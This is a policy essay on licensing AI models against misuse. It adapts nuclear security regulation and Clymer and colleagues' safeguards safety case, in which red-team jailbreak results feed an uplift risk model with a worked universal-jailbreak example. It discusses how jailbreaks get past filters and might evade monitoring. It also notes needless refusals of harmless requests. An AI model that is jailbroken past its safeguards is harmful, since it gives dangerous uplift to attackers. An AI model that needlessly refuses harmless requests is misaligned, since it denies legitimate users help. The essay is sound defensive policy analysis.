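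Real users may fare better than this calculation suggests, because test questions are often more borderline than everyday ones. In OpenAI's own, broader evaluations, Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models and handled harmful ones more safely. However, OpenAI tested the model without its filters, while SecureBio tested the safeguards together.

Developers can also make needless refusals less harmful. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it, so a programmer with an innocent question usually still gets help. OpenAI gives verified security researchers and biology organisations wider access, with monitoring and some absolute limits. A regulator could therefore specify a strong adversary for the public version of a model and a different one for the restricted version, perhaps someone with a stolen identity or a dishonest employee of an approved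 laboratory.

The balance also differs between domains. AISI notes that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to block without losing useful work. Cyber security is much harder, because companies need to find the same flaws in their own software that attackers look for. If strict filters stop defenders from using the best models while attackers turn to open ones, a demanding licence could leave software less secure. That is a good reason to set the adversary separately for each domain, and to test both how many legitimate requests a model refuses and how many harmful ones it answers.

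## Licences that depend on continued testing

A regulator who can't predict how attacks will improve could certify both that the safeguards were strong enough on the day of approval and that the developer could detect new attacks and respond before they did much harm. Nuclear security already works partly like this. When a force-on-force exercise shows that a plant's protection is inadequate, the operator must promptly add security measures. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* reports that 11 of 23 force-on-force inspections in 2012 found deficiencies, and that in one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set.

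*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and five colleagues, sets out an argument of this kind for AI and describes it as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". They wrote it for developers deciding whether to release a model, but a regulator could adapt it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, continuous testing or a jailbreak bounty could provide the ongoing measure of risk that the argument needs.

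### From red-team results to a risk estimate

The safety case concerns an AI assistant that runs on the developer's servers and could, without safeguards, give real help with some large-scale harm. The reference adversary is the lone novice with less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the assistant adds less than a threshold T to the expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths or dollars a year.

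The developer starts with a set of harmful requests. Experts write these to cover each stage of the route to harm, and keep them secret from the staff who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

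Account bans are tested separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the time needed to replace it is added to their totals. A second red team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust its results to account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

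An uplift model then converts the delay into risk. In simplified notation, the expected harm in a year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

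The red team's results enter through p(t):

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

A novice makes r requests at a rate of Q a day, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get them past the safeguards. If he would need 30 days with an unguarded assistant and evading the safeguards adds 90, he has the same chance of success after 120 days as he would have had after 30 without them. Many novices would give up before then.

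Clymer's team adds three policies, under which the developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below T, keeps testing it after release, and corrects any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if necessary. The main claim is that the risk forecast one month ahead stays below T even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. To check this, the developer simulates a universal jailbreak, defined here as an easily applied method that gets the same answers as unrestricted access. In the team's example, risk takes three months to reach T, so a one-month response is quick enough. The team calls the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

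This partly answers the argument that no bounded adversary can support a licence. The forecast already assumes that someone defeats every safeguard tomorrow, so it does not depend on a limit to attackers' inventiveness. Its limit comes from how long a novice needs to cause harm with an unguarded assistant.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented:

- Novices make 20 serious attempts a year, spread evenly, and each lasts 12 months.
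- A successful attempt causes $1 billion in damage.
- After 12 months, the chance of success is 5% with an unguarded assistant and 0.05% with no assistant.
- With an unguarded assistant, the chance rises with the cube of the time spent, so twice the time gives eight times the chance.
- For each day of useful work, the red team needs two days to get past the filters and refusals. The ban test adds a third.
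- T is $150 million a year in added expected harm.

A day of useful work now takes four days, so 12 months of effort achieves what three months would have achieved without safeguards. The chance of success is 5% × (3/12)³, or about 0.08%. Expected harm is $15.6 million a year with the assistant and $10 million without it, so the uplift is about $6 million. Without bans, the uplift would be about $27 million.

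Suppose a universal jailbreak then appears and every novice starts using it. Those already at work keep the progress they have made and continue four times as fast, while new attempts go at full speed from the start. If u is the fraction of a year since the jailbreak appeared, the expected harm, as a yearly rate, is:

$1 billion × [(1 + 3u)³/16 − 3u³]

Subtracting the $10 million that would have occurred anyway gives:

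| Time since the jailbreak appeared | Added expected harm, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Just before | $6 million |
| Just after | $53 million |
| 1 month | $110 million |
| 2 months | $187 million |
| 3 months | $278 million |
| 6 months | $592 million |
| 12 months | $990 million |

The estimate exceeds T after about 47 days, so a developer who responds within a month stays below it. If T were $100 million, the same developer would fail, even though the assistant adds only $6 million today. A regulator therefore has to consider the forecast as well as the current estimate.

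A partial jailbreak can matter for the same reason. Suppose one halves the total time novices need, so that a day of useful work takes two days instead of four. The added harm would level off at $115 million, below T. But if a universal jailbreak then appeared, the rate would jump at once to $240 million, leaving the developer no time to respond. To avoid this, the developer would have to fix the partial jailbreak while its current estimate was still below the threshold.

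### Where the forecast can fail

The estimate depends on how many people attempt serious harm and how long they persist, and there is very little data on either. If there were 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk in the example would pass T after about 13 days, so a one-month response would be too slow. If novices persisted for 18 months instead of 12, today's uplift would more than triple. Clymer's team calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose cautious values, but the team warns that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

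The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. That seems optimistic for a widely shared jailbreak, which could lead people to try who otherwise would not have.

Some harm happens too quickly for the argument to work. The safety case assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause harm, and leaves faster threats as an open question. This is a serious gap for cyber attacks, where someone might use a model's answer the same day. The approach is better suited to biological weapons, for which a novice may need months of laboratory work.

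The developer also has to notice the jailbreak. Its month begins when it identifies the rising risk, which may be well after the jailbreak starts circulating. In the example, a developer that took three weeks to notice and another 30 days to respond would finish on day 51, four days too late. The regulator's test should therefore be:

time to detect + time to respond < time until risk reaches T

Private jailbreaks are the hardest to detect. The hypothetical developer pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This should find many of the jailbreaks for sale, but someone who plans to use one has no reason to sell it. If three of the 20 novices each year had their own undetected universal jailbreak, the true uplift would be about $153 million, just above T, while the developer's estimate would still be $6 million.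 Better red-teaming wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference. Monitoring ordinary use might, unless the jailbreak also evaded the monitoring.

Finally, a developer cannot take back help it has already given. If it fixes the universal jailbreak after a month, novices keep the progress they made. The uplift then falls from $110 million to about $20 million rather than $6 million, and declines slowly from there as the novices' attempts end.

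This still assumes that the novices need more answers after the fix. The safety case assumes they make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. That is reasonable if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, but less so if they can ask for a complete plan. If every novice active during that month had saved all the answers they needed, the fix would not slow any of them down, and the estimate would still pass T on about day 47 even though the developer had met its deadline. A developer relying on this argument should test how much useful help someone can collect in a day, and might need to limit it.

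### Terms for the licence

Separate proposals already contain most of the terms such a licence would need. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have required twice-yearly audits of leading AI developers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) names Representative Ted Lieu as sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. For reactors, the NRC's *Part Index* lists a section on revoking, suspending and modifying licences for cause.

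| Term | What it could require | Closest proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A new safety case after a fixed period, or earlier if AI tools improve faster than expected | Buhl and colleagues |
| Retesting | New tests at set intervals, and whenever someone finds an important attack or the developer widens access | Great American AI Act draft for intervals; the July FRONTIER Act for new access; the AI Security Institute for new attacks |
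| Bounties | Rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks | Clymer's team |
| Reporting | Notice to the regulator within days of confirming a universal jailbreak | The July FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour rule, but only for more serious incidents |
| Restricting access | Limits on a dangerous use, or suspension of the model, if a fix would take too long | Clymer's team; Lieu's bill, by government order |
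| Revocation | Loss of the licence for hiding failures or repeatedly missing deadlines | The NRC for reactors; the EU for certified products |

Buhl and colleagues sketch an expiry rule that depends on more than the date. Their illustrative safety case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around a model, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. A similar rule could cover attackers. The regulator would allow for some expected improvement in jailbreaking, and the finding would lapse early if attackers improved faster than that.

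A serious new attack method could appear between twice-yearly audits, so such events have to trigger retesting too. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a move towards less frequent renewal for reactors, with a proposal to double the length of operating licence renewals from 20 years to 40. Most US reactors are already running beyond 40 years under approved programmes for managing ageing, according to the NRC, but AI developers have no comparable record of managing jailbreaks.

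The reporting duty could discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks. If every discovery led to a suspension, a company would do better to run a weak red team and find nothing. A regulator could reduce this incentive by penalising late reports, concealment and inadequate testing, but not the discovery itself. Paying rewards for finding jailbreaks through an independent body would also help, because the developer could not keep a report to itself.

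A regulator could test how the developer responds to a jailbreak. Clymer's team suggests that developers hold drills before release. A regulator could go further by having its own testers use an undisclosed jailbreak from ordinary accounts and recording how many days the developer takes to notice and fix it. Like a force-on-force exercise, this would test the whole system, and it would be better evidence than a written promise to respond within a month.

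Restricting access should usually come before revoking the licence. If a jailbreak affects only biology, the developer could block advanced biology questions for unverified users and leave everything else running. Neither step would affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so this kind of licence suits only models that stay on the developer's servers.

### The burden on developers

Large developers could easily afford continuous testing, but it would be a heavy expense for small ones. Ten full-time testers at $200 an hour would cost about $4 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company above the July FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold, but a fifth of revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million. A fair rule would require continuous testing only for models that could be dangerous without safeguards, and might let small developers share a testing service.

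Some of the work is already common. The Frontier Model Forum lists external red teams and bug bounties among the ways to test safeguards, and reports that some developers have begun to explore structured methods for estimating remaining risk from the results. The ban test also takes fairly little effort to maintain, because it needs repeating only when a developer changes its identity checks.

Buying jailbreaks on black markets is more troubling. It removes them from sale, but it gives people a reason to look for more, and some of the money will go to criminals. A legislature should decide whether it wants licensed companies to do this.

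The biggest drawback may be uncertainty, since a business that builds its product on a licensed model could lose access because of a jailbreak it had nothing to do with. That would be worth accepting when the alternative is a serious risk of mass casualties, but it is a reason to set T and the response rules in advance and to restrict only the affected use.

Regulators would also have to check the developer's assumptions. Buhl and colleagues note that critics of safety cases in other industries think such cases can create a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. An uplift model that gives precise-looking results but relies on a guess for the number of attackers could easily mislead a regulator without the staff to question it.

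### When the regulator changes the adversary

Continued testing will sometimes show that the reference adversary is too weak. The regulator then has to decide whether existing licensees must meet a stronger one. US nuclear law covers such cases in *§ 50.109 Backfitting* (eCFR). It defines a backfit as a change to a plant's design, equipment, procedures or organisation that results from a new regulation, or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one, after the plant has received a licence or permit covered by the rule.

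The NRC can normally require a backfit only after an analysis shows that it would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The analysis may cover the change in risk to the public, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and the added complexity of running it. Three exceptions apply:

- The change is necessary to make the plant comply with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments.
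- The change is necessary for adequate protection.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

The NRC must document its reasons for using an exception, but in an emergency it can act first and document them later. The operator can ordinarily choose how to reach the required level of protection. If the NRC has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost when choosing among adequate methods.

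The exceptions reflect a court ruling. In 1985 the NRC began requiring that a backfit's benefits justify its costs. A federal appeals court then held that the agency could not consider cost when setting the level of adequate protection, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The ruling came in 1987 and the revised rule in 1988, according to the NRC (1998).

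The choice of legal basis can affect how much protection the public gets. Because the NRC added the vehicle bomb to the design basis threat as a step beyond adequate protection, it had to weigh costs and benefits. The Federal Register (1994) explains that some plants could therefore propose barriers that gave substantial protection but did not fully meet the NRC's goals, if meeting them fully was not worth the extra cost. After operators objected to the schedule, the NRC also extended the deadline for installing barriers from 360 days to 18 months.

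The line between the two legal bases is not always obvious. An NRC table of past orders shows that in 2012 the agency required reliable containment vents as necessary for adequate protection. In 2013 it required vents that could also work in a severe accident, but as a cost-justified improvement. Operators have good reason to challenge a weak justification. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* records that the agency dropped a proposed requirement for radiation dose assessments after a commenter argued that the NRC had not shown it was necessary for adequate protection.

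The effect of an AI backfit rule would depend on how the licence defined the attacker. If the licence limited the attacker's resources but allowed the use of current tools, a developer whose safeguards failed against a new jailbreak would be out of compliance, so the regulator could demand a repair without weighing its cost. If the licence instead listed known jailbreaks, each addition to the list might count as a backfit, and the developer could contest it while people were using the new jailbreak.

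The NRC made a similar choice in its 2007 revision, changing "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including". According to the Federal Register (2007), it did this to give itself flexibility in defining the range of weapons. But the backfit rule also covers new staff interpretations, so the NRC might still have to justify a stronger attacker.

A real change of adversary, such as replacing the novice with a team that has millions of dollars, would be a backfit under either kind of licence. The regulator would have to show that the benefits justified the costs, or find that adequate protection now required the change. The cost-benefit case could be very hard to make because it would depend on the same scarce data as the uplift model. In the worked example, the assistant adds only $6 million a year in expected harm before the jailbreak appears. A regulator who counted only that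 harm could not justify a $20 million improvement in response times, even though a quick response keeps the risk below T when a jailbreak appears.

There is a reasonable case for giving AI developers some protection of this kind, because without it a regulator could raise the standard after every alarming headline and companies would not know what they had to build. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a bill that would give regulators much more discretion. The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would require permits for work on "advanced" AI and let a new department adjust the definition as the technology improved.

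The nuclear rule protects investments that are unusually expensive to change. Moving a wall at a reactor can take months and may require a shutdown, while AI developers can often change a filter in days and replace whole models within a year. An AI rule could therefore require new models to withstand a stronger adversary immediately and give existing models a short deadline to do the same. Long exemptions for old models would be risky, because attackers can switch to them.

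The NRC may soon face tighter limits on requiring design changes. Executive Order 14300 directed it to restrict the circumstances in which it can do so once construction is under way, according to Power Magazine. The July proposal would set new thresholds for changes that the NRC initiates under two of its licensing frameworks, Nuclear News reports. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

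An AI backfit rule would also need a minimum level of protection that cost could not override. The July FRONTIER Act has no such minimum because it allows a catastrophic risk if the model's benefits outweigh it. If Congress added a backfit rule to that test, a developer could cite its model's benefits to justify the original safeguards, then cite the cost of better safeguards to oppose a stronger reference adversary. A threshold like T could supply the minimum if Congress or the regulator set it instead of the developer.
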